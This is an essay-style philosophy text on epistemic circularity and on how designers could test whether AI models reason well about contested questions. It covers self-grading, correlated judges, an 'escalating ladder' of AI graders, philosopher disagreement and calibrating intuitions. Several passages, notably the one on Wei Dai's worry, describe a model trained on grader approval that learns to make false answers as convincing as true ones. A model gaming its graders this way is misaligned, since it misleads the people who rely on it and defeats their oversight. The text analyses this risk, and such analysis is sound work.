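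On Bergmann's view, Roxanne's reasoning may be harmless if it has never occurred to her to doubt the gauge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would make it too easy for people who are simply ignorant about a source to learn that it is reliable. But the designers have good reason to doubt each of the four machines, because they know that at least three must be wrong about the chicken. Even on Bergmann's view, which allows some circular reasoning, a machine's own judgement that it is reliable can't remove that doubt.

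### How far to trust an untested source

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, distinguishes bootstrapping from self-verification, in which a source vouches for itself directly. In his example of self-verification, Raymond visits an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes. But a knave would also say yes, and so would half of the fools. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the chance that the islander is a knight from 33 to 40 per cent, but it raises the chance that he is a knave by the same amount. Raymond should still expect him to answer half of all further questions correctly.

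Barnett thinks that Roxanne goes wrong at step 2, before she has drawn any conclusion about the gauge. Suppose that the gauge has five possible readings. A gauge that picked one at random each day would be right ten days in a row about once in 9.8 million (5^10) attempts. So if Roxanne were justified in believing that the gauge had been right on all ten days, she could be almost certain that its readings weren't random. She clearly can't be, so Barnett concludes that she wasn't justified in believing the readings.

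He replaces her trust with a rule. Your confidence in what a source tells you should equal its expected reliability, which is the average of the reliabilities it might have, weighted by how probable you think each one is:

expected reliability = Σ Pr(reliability = *r*) × *r*

If you think a source of yes-or-no answers is equally likely to be perfect or guessing, the probability that a given answer is right is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. This assumes you have no other reason to find that answer more or less believable. The probability will still be 0.75 after a thousand questions unless you learn something about the answers from elsewhere.

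A reliabilist may complain that this rule denies Roxanne the justification that a reliable gauge ought to give her, but it seems right for the designers, whatever we say about Roxanne. Suppose that machine 7 is one of the last four, and that it is right about 82 per cent of the open questions while each of the others is right about 2 per cent. The designers don't know which machine is which, so the expected reliability of any one of them is 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 22 per cent. They should therefore be 22 per cent confident in machine 7's fraction for the chicken, and reading and admiring more of its essays should not change that.

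### Checks from outside, and tests that can fail

Roxanne could have checked her gauge with a dipstick. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* builds this kind of check into reliabilism by adding a second condition. To be justified, a belief must come from a reliable method, and that method must also have agreed often enough in the past with the believer's other methods. We distrust crystal balls because the gazer's predictions don't match what we later observe. Roxanne fails the condition at step 2, since she has never compared the gauge with anything. Most drivers meet it without trying, because they have noticed how much petrol they can put in when the gauge reads a quarter, or have run out, and they don't have to remember noticing.

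Checking one method against another is close to what engineers do. The paper suggests that the makers of the first radar speed gun probably tried it on a car that they were also timing with a stopwatch over a measured stretch of road. But it also compares method coherence to people setting their watches by one another without a standard clock, who will all arrive at the same time, which may be the wrong time. Similarly, a machine's views on chickens can agree with its views on pigs, and with several other machines' views on both, and still be wrong.

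Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, raises a different objection to Roxanne's procedure, that it is a "no-lose" investigation. An investigation is no-lose if you aren't justified in believing the conclusion at the start, you know in advance that you won't find evidence against it, and you know that if it is true you will end up justified in believing it. In his example, the King of England has heard an unreliable rumour that the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. Giacomo talks all evening, and every word happens to be true. It would be absurd for the King to conclude from this that the rumour was right, and Titelbaum argues that the King's conclusion can't be justified on any correct theory of justification.

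Roxanne knows before she begins that she will record ten matches, so she fails for the same reason as the King. If she had checked with a dipstick, she might have found the tank empty. But requiring that a test be able to fail doesn't rule out every worthless test. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* points out that a gazer who asks the crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable might see the answer no, so the test is worthless even though it can fail. The same is true of testing a machine by tossing a coin.

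### A model that marks its own work

A language model sometimes finds a mistake in an argument it wrote earlier, so its marking isn't as empty as Roxanne's. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that if a witness has given a rich body of testimony, we can judge the witness by using that testimony critically. A barrister can often expose a liar from the transcript alone. Similarly, a machine contradicts itself if it holds that a chicken's pain matters a tenth as much as a person's and that pains simply add up, but also that one person's pain is worse than the equally intense pain of twenty chickens.

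But passing such a test is weaker evidence of reliability than failing it is of unreliability. Suppose that a model answers some yes-or-no questions and later marks its own answers, and that it has the same independent chance *p* of being right each time. It will agree with itself on a share *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the questions. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with itself on 82 per cent of them (0.81 + 0.01), and so will a model that is right 10 per cent of the time. If a model agrees with itself only half the time, the designers know that it is doing no better than guessing, but they can't tell from a high score whether it is very good or very bad. In practice the model will probably make many of the same mistakes both times, which raises the score further without making the model any more accurate.

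A model may also judge its own arguments too leniently. Designers can test for this by having it grade two sets of answers to checkable questions, one its own and one another model's, with the same number of errors in each. If it misses more of its own errors, they can correct its grades on that kind of question. But they can't be sure that the same correction is right for questions they can't check, such as those about chickens.

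### When several machines agree

The obvious remedy is to use other machines as judges. Suppose three judges each have an independent 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. All three will be right 34.3 per cent of the time and all three wrong 2.7 per cent of the time, so when all three agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time.

Suppose that on half of the questions all three repeat whatever their common training text suggests, which is also right 70 per cent of the time. They will then agree on 68.5 per cent of the questions instead of 37, but when they agree they will be right only 76 per cent of the time. So the more the judges rely on a common source, the more often they agree and the weaker the evidence their agreement provides. Agreement can even be evidence against an answer, since three independent judges who are each right only 40 per cent of the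 time will be right in only 23 per cent of the cases where they agree.

The seven models that agreed about Newcomb's problem might be like either set of judges. Deciding how many independent judges they amount to is a practical form of the old difficulty about process types. If two models learned the same arguments from the same books and websites, asking the second may be more like reading the gauge again than checking it with a dipstick.

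Designers can measure shared errors on checkable questions. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random. If they pick the same one two thirds of the time, they are probably making the same mistakes for the same reasons, and the designers should count them as fewer than two independent judges. On open questions, nobody can tell which of the models' agreements are shared errors. Even so, two models that often make the same mistakes in arithmetic and biology would be a poor choice for a panel on ethics.

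### The escalating ladder

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes a more ambitious use of machine judges. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. Few philosophers could match the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, but most can see that he was very good. So human philosophers would grade AIs, and developers would modify the AIs to score better, until the AIs were somewhat more competent than most philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, and so on, in an "escalating ladder". The graders would reward skill rather than agreement with their own views, although they would mark down reasoning that led to a conclusion as bad as a flat Earth.

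No machine on this ladder grades its own work, but the evidence that the third generation is good comes from the second generation's grades, and the evidence that those grades are reliable comes from the first generation's. Jonathan Weisberg has proposed a rule against a similar way of multiplying evidence, which *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* explains with ravens. If you have seen 100 ravens and all were black, you can infer that the next will be black, but you can't then count that unseen raven as a 101st piece of evidence. A grade from the fifth generation is partly like the unseen raven. It can't make the designers more confident in the fourth generation, because the fourth generation's grades were their reason for trusting the fifth.

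The ladder most resembles the jester's performance when developers modify a machine until its grader is satisfied. They know in advance that the final machine will get high marks, whether it has learned to reason better or only to impress the grader. They could reduce this problem by keeping some graders out of training and using them only once, at the end. They could also include essays with known, well-hidden mistakes among those being graded, to test whether the graders notice.

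New information does enter the ladder in some places. A later machine may find a contradiction that everyone below it missed, and the designers can then check it for themselves. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several different AIs to grade the next generation and trusting the results where they converge. Agreement would be impressive if the ladders had started far apart. If philosophers who favoured equal weight for chickens graded the first machines on one ladder, philosophers who favoured none graded those on another, and both ladders ended at a tenth of equal weight, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to the graders' prejudices. It would be less impressive if all the machines had learned from the same texts, which might have pulled them towards that figure.

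The ladders might also never converge. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, in which case we could never choose between them by grading for skill. But the essay argues that if philosophical skill were purely formal, humans couldn't know as much philosophy as they do, such as that the external world is real. That may be so, but hardly anyone disputes this example. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a probability puzzle that still divides philosophers. A grader who held the opposite view might well count that answer as a lapse in skill.

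Much also depends on whether each generation is a better grader than the last. If human philosophers have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving the first generation, and each generation has the same chance of wrongly approving the next, the chance that the first five approvals are all sound is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. It keeps falling as more generations are added. If the chance of a mistake instead halves with each approval, the chance that the first five are all sound is 82 per cent, and it never falls below 81 per cent, however many generations follow. More than half of the remaining risk then comes from the first approval, which human philosophers make.

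## What disagreement shows about philosophers as judges

Human philosophers would give the first grades on the escalating ladder, and most other plans for testing a philosophical machine also rely on them at some point. If a panel of experts judged most of machine 7's answers to be right, that would be about the most direct evidence designers could get. But its value depends on how often the experts are right about open questions, which are the questions they disagree on.

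### Goldberg's three claims

Goldberg (2009), in *Reliabilism in Philosophy*, presents three claims that seem defensible one at a time but can't all be true:

1. A belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it.
2. On contested matters in philosophy, philosophers don't form their beliefs reliably.
3. Some of their beliefs on these matters are justified.

Many philosophers deny that justification requires reliability. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, which covers 1,785 philosophers surveyed in 2020, only 34 per cent of those who answered the question about justification favoured reliabilism, although some of the others may still think reliability necessary. The best reason to deny that it is necessary is probably the case of Renée, the demon's victim, whose beliefs seem justified even though her perception is unreliable. A careful philosopher's beliefs might likewise seem justified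 even though her philosophical judgement is unreliable.

Lo Guercio, in *A puzzle for philosophers*, discusses a related way out. "Justified" can mean that nobody could blame you for your belief, or that your belief would be knowledge if it were true. Knowledge plausibly requires reliability but blamelessness doesn't, so perhaps philosophers are justified only in the sense of being blameless. Lo Guercio replies that philosophers who accept Goldberg's first two claims and still hold a contested belief are to blame for it. The dispute matters little to designers, because even a blameless panel can give high marks to false answers.

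It seems worse to give up the claim that some contested philosophical beliefs are justified. In a 2009 paper, Goldberg asks us to consider someone intelligent, careful and well read who weighs every objection and never arrives at a justified belief. If philosophy does this to people, he wondered, "What sort of shady activity is philosophy anyway"? He has since accepted the conclusion he was resisting. In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, he holds that belief is unreasonable when a dispute among equally competent people is part of a wider dispute, has a substantial following on at least two sides, and has lasted through many rounds of argument. The dispute over Newcomb's problem fits this description well. He recommends that philosophers regard their views as defensible instead of believing them. They can think the evidence favours their side a little while admitting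 that it is too weak for belief. This seems a sensible attitude for someone writing a philosophy paper, but a panel that took it could hardly fail a machine for defending a different view.

Olson (2019), in *Epistemic Progress Despite Systematic Disagreement*, thinks that Goldberg gives up too much, because disagreement is only one part of a philosopher's evidence and usually calls for humility rather than suspending judgement about everything. Suppose Bert's colleagues define knowledge as justified true belief, and Bert imagines looking at a trusted clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. He would have a justified true belief about the time, but he wouldn't know the time. If Bert is the first to notice this, nobody has yet answered him, and it would be strange to call his conclusion unreasonable just because epistemologists often disagree. Most epistemologists now accept that such cases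 are a serious problem for the definition.

Bert's example is encouraging for anyone who wants philosophers to judge a machine's new arguments, but philosophers were slow to recognize what such cases show. Bertrand Russell published the stopped clock case in 1948, and philosophers widely took such cases to refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief only after Edmund Gettier published two of his own in 1963.

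Lo Guercio reconstructs three arguments that Goldberg gives for the remaining claim, that philosophers are unreliable on contested matters. First, if philosophers share a method and it leads them to incompatible conclusions, most of those conclusions can't be true. Second, if they use the same methods as everyone else, their disagreement suggests that those methods are unreliable in philosophy, as eyesight is in bad light. Third, even philosophers whose methods are reliable have a defeater, because so many able colleagues disagree with them.

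Lo Guercio answers that philosophers often differ about what counts as evidence, how much weight to give it, and what they want from a theory. For example, some rely heavily on intuitions about imaginary cases, and others distrust them. When two philosophers differ in this way, their disagreement doesn't discredit a shared method or give either of them much reason to think they have misapplied their own. These differences may well explain why philosophers disagree, but they don't make philosophers any more accurate. Designers would need to know whose standards were good before they could choose a panel.

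Lo Guercio also argues that the claim of unreliability undermines itself. The claim is philosophical and contested, so if it is true, the philosophers who believe it didn't form that belief reliably. Goldberg admits that his later scepticism seems to defeat itself in a similar way. The objection would matter more if we had only philosophical arguments to go on, but we can get a slightly weaker claim by counting.

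### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose that *N* people answer a question and that *n* of them give the most popular answer. If the answers are incompatible, at most one is true, so at most *n* people are right and the group's accuracy can't exceed *n*/*N*. This limit holds whichever answer is true, so we can use it without a criterion of good philosophy. Over several questions, average accuracy can't exceed the average share of the most popular answer.

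Fumerton (2010), in *You Can't Trust a Philosopher*, makes the same kind of argument without the numbers. He says that most philosophers reject each positive view on a typical question, and that most philosophical views must therefore be false.

We can work out the ceiling for three questions from the PhilPapers survey. The first is Newcomb's problem. The second is whether you would survive if a teletransporter destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere from new matter. The third is about "zombies", imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no conscious experience. Respondents could say that zombies are inconceivable, conceivable but impossible, or possible. "Other" in the table includes everyone who didn't choose exactly one of the listed answers.

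| Question | Answers | Ceiling for all respondents | Ceiling for those who chose one listed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 38.5%, one box 30.7%, other 30.8% | 38.5% | 55.6% |
| Teletransporter | Death 39.7%, survival 34.8%, other 25.5% | 39.7% | 53.3% |
| Zombies | Conceivable but impossible 35.8%, possible 24.2%, inconceivable 15.8%, other 24.2% | 35.8% | 47.2% |

On average, then, at most 38 per cent of respondents were right about these questions. That figure would be no higher even if everyone who answered "other" held the same true view, because "other" is never the largest group. Leaving these respondents out may be fairer, since many of them may have been undecided, and doing so raises the average maximum to 52 per cent.

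Suppose a designer asks a randomly chosen philosopher with a definite view whether a machine was right to recommend two boxes. The philosopher has a 55.6 per cent chance of judging the answer correctly if taking two boxes is right, but a 44.4 per cent chance, worse than a coin toss, if taking one box is right.

The calculation assumes that incompatible answers can't both be true. (About 12 per cent of the philosophers who answered a question about contradictions lean towards thinking some are true, but presumably few of them would say this about the answers to the question about boxes.) It also assumes that the answers are incompatible. The survey's question about ethical theories is less suitable because some respondents favoured more than one theory. Thirty-seven per cent favoured virtue ethics, but only 25 per cent favoured it alone.

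Even if most philosophers could be right about a question, that doesn't show that they are. About 78 per cent of respondents accept only the view that there is an external world and that we can know about it, so as many as 78 per cent might be right. If the sceptics are right, only about 5 per cent of respondents are.

### Which philosophers to ask

The ceiling applies to the average philosopher, so a minority may still be very reliable. The most popular answer could even be true every time, in which case a designer should follow the largest group. Designers would therefore want to know whether some philosophers are more reliable than others, and specialists are the obvious group to check.

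*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online analysis of the same survey, reports that of the 48 decision theorists who answered on Newcomb's problem, 73 per cent would take both boxes and 21 per cent would take one. The highest possible accuracy therefore rises from 38.5 to 73 per cent. The specialists are much more accurate than other philosophers if taking both boxes is right, and less accurate if taking one is right. The analysis calls them "astonishingly wrong". They may favour taking both boxes because they have learned something that other philosophers haven't, or because people who already find causal reasoning compelling are more likely to take up decision theory. Most of these specialists would have failed all seven of the language models that favoured one box.

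Fumerton explains why it is so hard to choose the better judges. He starts with cases where disagreement clearly matters. If you add a column of figures and get 5,432, and someone equally good at arithmetic gets 5,433, you should lose confidence in your answer. Other disagreements hardly matter. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens another door that he knows is empty and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, from a third to two thirds, but most people insist that it makes no difference. Fumerton once made the same mistake. He doesn't lose confidence when others make it now, because he understands how it arises and expects them to agree once they work through the reasoning.

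He thinks we can keep our justification when someone disagrees with us if we have good reason to believe that we have better evidence, that we have used the same evidence better, or that something is wrong with the other person's thinking. In philosophy it is hard to claim better evidence, because our opponents have usually read the same books. But the disagreement over the column of figures worried us only because we had reason to think the other person reliable at adding. We have no similar reason to think other philosophers reliable, since they contradict one another so much. So their disagreement with us is weak evidence that we are wrong.

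Fumerton sees that the record that discredits his opponents also discredits him. He could try to identify the reliable philosophers by working out some philosophical truths and checking who else had found them, but he would then count as reliable only those who mostly agreed with him. Designers who picked a panel this way would mostly hear their own opinions repeated by people with better credentials.

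The Monty Hall case suggests that designers could look for panels whose members disagree strongly at first but agree after working through the reasons together. Their agreement is better evidence than a vote, provided they didn't just give in to the most confident member.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They argue that people agree more easily on how good a philosophical argument is than on whether its conclusion is true, especially if they can see what the argument is replying to. They collected 951 critiques of short position texts, about half of them written by language models. They rated how central each critique's target was, how successfully the critique attacked it, and how correct and clear the critique was, among other things, and gave each an overall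 score between 0 and 1.

One position text contains a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the second premise has moral content, because it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

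Cooper and colleagues tested how closely they agreed in rating 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours, under instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the different scores, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

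The three large disagreements that remained were about how to interpret a text, whether a position had already taken an objection into account, and how compelling an imaginary example was. Cooper and colleagues also admit that rating an argument sometimes means taking a side. If a critique is little more than the claim that one ought to take one box, a rater can't judge its strength without some view about Newcomb's problem.

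The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments with 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI reports an estimate that even an ideal model's scores would correlate at only about 0.85 with the experts' average, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. This is still impressive agreement for essay marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five experts marked 60 sets of short physics essays, and the average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.054, which is almost zero. Their marks differed by only about 7 points out of 100 on average, so they may have thought most of the essays about equally good. Still, experts can disagree about essays even in a subject with plenty of checkable questions, and a detailed rubric may help a great deal.

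The agreement among Cooper's raters could also reflect shared blind spots, since most of them belonged to the team that designed the study and wrote the rubric. The paper acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results. Agreement about Aunt Dahlia among a panel of Kantians, utilitarians and followers of Derrida would be more impressive.

Designers could grade every argument perfectly and still not know which conclusions are true, because two machines can argue equally well for opposite conclusions. Cooper and colleagues reply that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments, so better judgements about arguments should help. That is probably right, but it doesn't show how much they would help.

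### Machines that learn what graders like

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, asked philosophy scholars and students in China to grade answers to philosophical questions without knowing whether a professor or a language model had written them. They repeated the experiment each year with a newer model. On a five-point scale, the model's average rose from 2.85 in 2023 to 3.75 in 2024 and 4.35 in 2025, while the professors' average rose from 3.45 to 3.82 and then 3.91. In 2025 the graders rated the model higher on every dimension, including originality (3.8 to 3.6).

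In interviews over the same period, the graders became more convinced that AI couldn't really do philosophy. One said that true profundity means questioning what seems self-evident, whereas AI is a master of soothing "philosophy soup". Perhaps these graders were prejudiced, and their blind grades reflected what they really thought of the answers. Or perhaps the answers were soothing rather than profound, and the graders liked them anyway. The study is too small to settle much. It began with 16 graders, many of them students, and four had dropped out by the third year. Participants received 40 yuan (about six dollars) a year, so the professors may not have tried their hardest. But a larger study of the same kind would also have difficulty settling the question, because graders who can't tell truth from plausibility will reward both.

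Wei Dai, who described the black-box approach, has argued in online discussions that we shouldn't train AIs to give answers that sound plausible to people. People who start out confused can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take, as the analytic, continental and non-Western traditions show. An AI trained for plausibility might lead us down any of these paths, so we would have little assurance of reaching the truth. Such training would also make it harder to tell whether the AI was competent. Dai would prefer to train it some other way, have an independent reason to expect it to be good at philosophy, and use plausibility only to detect errors.

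Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of a machine's answers are true, and graders approve 90 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. They approve 62 per cent of the answers overall (0.54 + 0.08), and 87 per cent of the approved answers are true. Suppose developers then train the machine on the graders' approval, and it learns to make its false answers as convincing as its true ones. The graders now approve 90 per cent of all its answers, but only 60 per cent of the approved answers are true. The machine seems much better, but its answers are no more accurate than before, and the graders' approval no longer helps to distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

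Dai worries about this kind of false security. Hardly anyone will rely on AIs for philosophy if they are obviously bad at it, but if they seem to improve without really doing so, many people will start to trust them and may be hard to dissuade. We would expect the rising scores in Meng and colleagues' experiment whether the models had become better philosophers or only better writers.

One reply to Dai was that every alternative to judging by plausibility also relies on it. A model that imitates human philosophers will produce what people find plausible, and a consistency test selects for a particular kind of plausibility. People also choose among their own ideas by how good they seem. This is partly right, but a grader who sees an answer only after training is still better placed to judge it than one whose approval shaped it, as the example shows.

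A more hopeful reply is that people recognise good philosophy better than they produce it, as the escalating ladder proposal assumes. Bert's clock gives this some support, since many philosophers who had never thought of such a case could see the point once Gettier had made it. Cooper and colleagues' results don't bear on this directly, because they compare judging arguments with judging conclusions, not with writing arguments.

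But the skill that people recognise may not be a skill at finding the truth. Fumerton remarks that two students can give opposite criticisms of a position and each get an A+. He thinks teachers mostly reward a plausible and coherent story. They don't work out what percentage of a student's arguments are sound. Similarly, philosophers who admire Parfit often reject his conclusions. If graders can recognise coherence and ingenuity more easily than they can produce them, they can help to train a machine that is more coherent and ingenious than they are. Dai's plan also requires a reason to expect true answers that doesn't depend on how good they sound, and designers would have to look beyond the graders to find it.

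## Calibrating on known cases: telescopes, experts and intuitions

One such reason would be a good record on cases whose answers we know independently. Testing an instrument, or any other source of belief, on such cases is called calibrating it. A shopkeeper may check the scales with a one-kilogram weight before weighing apples, and hardly anyone worries about the step from the weight to the apples. The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed taking a much larger step with AI, from checkable questions to open philosophical ones. Astronomers took a comparably bold step four centuries ago, and it only partly succeeded.

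### Towers, mountains and stars

Galileo built his telescopes by trial and error, with little idea of why they worked. This hardly mattered on Earth, because anyone who doubted what a telescope showed of a distant tower could walk over and look. In 1610 he reported in *The Sidereal Messenger* that the Moon had mountains and that Jupiter had four moons. He warned readers that they would need a telescope that made objects look at least 20 times closer to see these things. Nobody could travel to the Moon or Jupiter to check what the telescope showed.

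Martin Horky, who worked for an astronomer in Bologna, published a pamphlet against the discoveries in the same year. According to IMSS's *Martin Horky*, a biography from a museum of science history in Florence, he thought Jupiter's moons were an optical illusion and accused Galileo of being after money. Most of his arguments were weak, but he had one reasonable complaint. He had tried Galileo's telescope, and he wrote to Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on Earth but deceived people in the sky, where it showed single stars as double.

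Philip Kitcher thinks Galileo had a good answer to this kind of doubt. Galileo persuaded his peers that they had no more reason to distrust the telescope when it was pointed at the sky than when it was used in some part of the Earth where nobody had yet tried it. In *Real Realism*, Kitcher calls this the Galilean strategy and uses it to argue that our ways of learning about everyday objects can also tell us about things we can't observe. In *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, Magnus (2003) doubts that we can infer truth from success in this way, though he thinks the strategy supports belief in many unobservable things in other ways.

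Galileo's strategy is to trust an instrument in new places until someone gives us a reason not to. This worked for the Moon's mountains but not for the sizes of stars. Through an early telescope, a bright star looked like a small disc. Galileo took the stars to be distant suns and used the sizes of the discs to judge how far away they were (Graney and Sipes 2008, *Regarding the Potential Impact of Double Star Observations*). His contemporary Simon Marius also took the discs to be real, and concluded that the stars were too close for Copernicus to be right that the Earth goes round the Sun (Scientific American, *Galileo backed Copernicus despite data*).

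Both of them were misled, because the discs came from the telescope. Light spreads slightly as it passes through a small opening, so even a point of light produces a disc. In a small telescope the disc might be five seconds of arc wide, while even the stars that look largest from Earth are about a twentieth of a second wide. The telescope therefore made stars look at least a hundred times too wide. It blurred towers and the Moon in the same way, but the Moon is about 1,800 seconds of arc across, so nobody would notice. Galileo could have tested his telescope on many towers without finding the problem, because the blur was so small compared with the objects he was looking at.

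People could still find it without knowing the true size of any star. In 1659 the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens wrote that stars would look like points through a lens darkened with smoke. Smoke on a lens should make a real disc dimmer, not smaller. So astronomers could find out that the sizes they saw through a telescope depended partly on something unrelated to the stars.

### Cummins's answer key

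Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, argued that philosophers can't calibrate their intuitions on known cases, as Galileo did with his telescope. Roughly, you have an intuition when a claim seems true to you as you consider it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives the example that a fully rational person doesn't believe both a statement and its denial.

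Cummins thinks that philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium between principles and cases are using ordinary scientific method under another name. Scientists also build theories to fit their observations, and sometimes dismiss an awkward observation as noise. They can then use a theory to predict what they haven't observed, but their confidence in the prediction depends on how far they trust the observations behind it. Scientists can calibrate their instruments to find out how far to trust them. For philosophers to do the same with intuitions, they would need an answer key. In Cummins's view, the key would have to meet four conditions:

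- It must tell us about the same facts that the intuitions are about.
- It must not come from the intuitions we are testing.
- It must not come from any other source that itself needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts.
- It must not consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, since there would be no point in giving anyone the test.

Cummins concludes that intuition is "epistemologically useless, since it can be calibrated only when it is not needed". Bert, for example, has the intuition that someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time. To test this intuition, we would need a list of cases in which we knew by some other means who had knowledge and who didn't. Asking more eminent philosophers would only give us more intuitions. The only other means Cummins allows is a complete theory of knowledge that we accept for its simplicity, fertility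 and other virtues. We could check intuitions against such a theory, but we could also use it to work out who knows what in every other case, so we would no longer need the intuitions.

Designers choosing among machines seem to face the same dilemma. If they had a complete and trustworthy theory of how much animals' pain matters, they could check every machine's answer about the chicken, but they could also work out the answer themselves.

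Cummins slightly overstates his case, since people often calibrate one source against another and then have good reason to use both. A clinic may check a quick test for an infection against a laboratory culture that takes three days, and keep using the quick test because patients can't wait. Similarly, a theory of ethics might give the right answers only after months of calculation. But nobody has such a theory, so Cummins's argument still leaves philosophers without known answers to check their intuitions against.

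He also thinks that intuitions probably derive from theories we hold without realising it, and that these theories are probably inaccurate. If so, philosophers can always dismiss an opponent's intuition as the product of a bad theory, and the opponent cannot prove otherwise.

### Irikefe's reply from eyesight

In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* (2024), Irikefe replies that Cummins demands more of intuition than anyone demands of the senses. In an eye test, an ophthalmologist compares the letters you read from a chart with those printed there. But the ophthalmologist has to see the chart too, and so relies on eyesight that itself needs calibrating. If another ophthalmologist has tested it, we can ask who tested that one, and eventually we reach someone whose eyes nobody has tested. The telescope fails Cummins's conditions in the same way, because people knew the sizes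 and shapes of towers by looking at them. Since eye tests do tell us something, Irikefe concludes that the conditions are too strict.

One might answer, following Weatherson (2003), that we can check sight by touch and hearing, but that it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that could check one another. Irikefe replies that the other senses need calibrating too, so checking one sense by another is like using an uncalibrated mercury thermometer to calibrate a platinum one.

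But people can learn a lot by comparing uncalibrated thermometers. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault had no thermometer that he knew to be correct, so he looked for a type whose instruments agreed with one another even when they were made differently. Mercury thermometers made with different sorts of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. This gave him a good reason to reject mercury for precise work at high temperatures, though it didn't prove that the air thermometers were right. Our senses can also disagree. A straight stick in water looks bent but feels straight, so when sight and touch do agree about a stick, their agreement is some evidence that they are right.

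Irikefe therefore seems right that the answer key needn't come from an already calibrated source, but this doesn't put intuition on a par with sight. A source needs to be checked against another, independent source that could have contradicted it, and philosophers have found few such sources for intuitions about open questions.

Avner Baz, another critic whom Irikefe discusses, draws a related contrast between everyday and philosophical uses of words. If you tell a friend that the plumber knows your address, and the plumber never arrives, your friend can complain. When a philosopher says whether an imaginary person knows something, the worst that can happen is that other philosophers disagree. Irikefe answers that having a stake can make people's judgement worse. In a 2017 survey of almost 700 Americans, 15 per cent of Donald Trump's voters said that a photograph of the half-empty crowd area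 at his inauguration showed more people than one of the full area at Barack Obama's, compared with 3 per cent of non-voters. That is a fair warning about partisans, but we know those voters were wrong only because anyone can compare the two photographs.

### A partial answer key

Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, proposed a less demanding kind of test. We can sometimes calibrate an instrument without already knowing the right answer for everything we want to measure. Their "extrapolative calibration" requires a partial certified basis, which is a set of cases in which we know that the instrument is accurate. It also requires a theory of the instrument, an account of how it works that gives us reason to expect the same accuracy elsewhere. For Galileo, the towers were the basis. His theory of the instrument was thin, and a better one would have given him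 reason to doubt what the telescope showed of the stars.

This avoids Cummins's dilemma, because with a partial key we still need the instrument for the remaining cases. Weinberg and colleagues nevertheless doubt that philosophers can use it yet. Some of our intuitions have a good claim to be accurate, such as everyday judgements about who knows what or whether an act was cruel, but we have no theory that would extend their accuracy to the strange cases that philosophers discuss. We do have theories that would extend the accuracy of other intuitions to philosophy, such as those that seem especially clear or that experts have after long reflection, but nobody has shown that these intuitions are accurate to begin with. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that philosophers have no good option at present but might find one in future.

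Irikefe thinks they already have one. The basis is our everyday judgements, and the theory is that we judge philosophical examples with the same abilities. Humans didn't evolve a special faculty for philosophy, so we presumably decide whether the man with the stopped clock knows the time in the same way we decide whether a neighbour knows that the shops are shut. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel compares this to recognising a friend's face.

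Irikefe limits this to examples with "mundane realism", meaning that the events could easily happen in the world as it is, even if they are rare. Winning the lottery counts, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. Cases where people split in two or travel by teletransporter don't count, because biology or physics would have to change.

Experiments give the proposal some support. In one example, a man whose wife has had a heart attack rings a hospital and hears that it has a patient with her name. He concludes that she is in hospital, and he is right, but she is in a different one. Edouard Machery and colleagues put this case to people in 23 countries, who spoke 17 languages, and between about 70 and 90 per cent of them denied that the man knew his wife was in hospital. A study from 2001 had found large cultural differences over a similar case, but later researchers couldn't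 reproduce them. Some other differences may come from the wording of the test. When researchers rewrote a Japanese version of a famous example about names to remove a grammatical ambiguity, the share of people who gave one of the two answers rose from 30.6 to 50 per cent.

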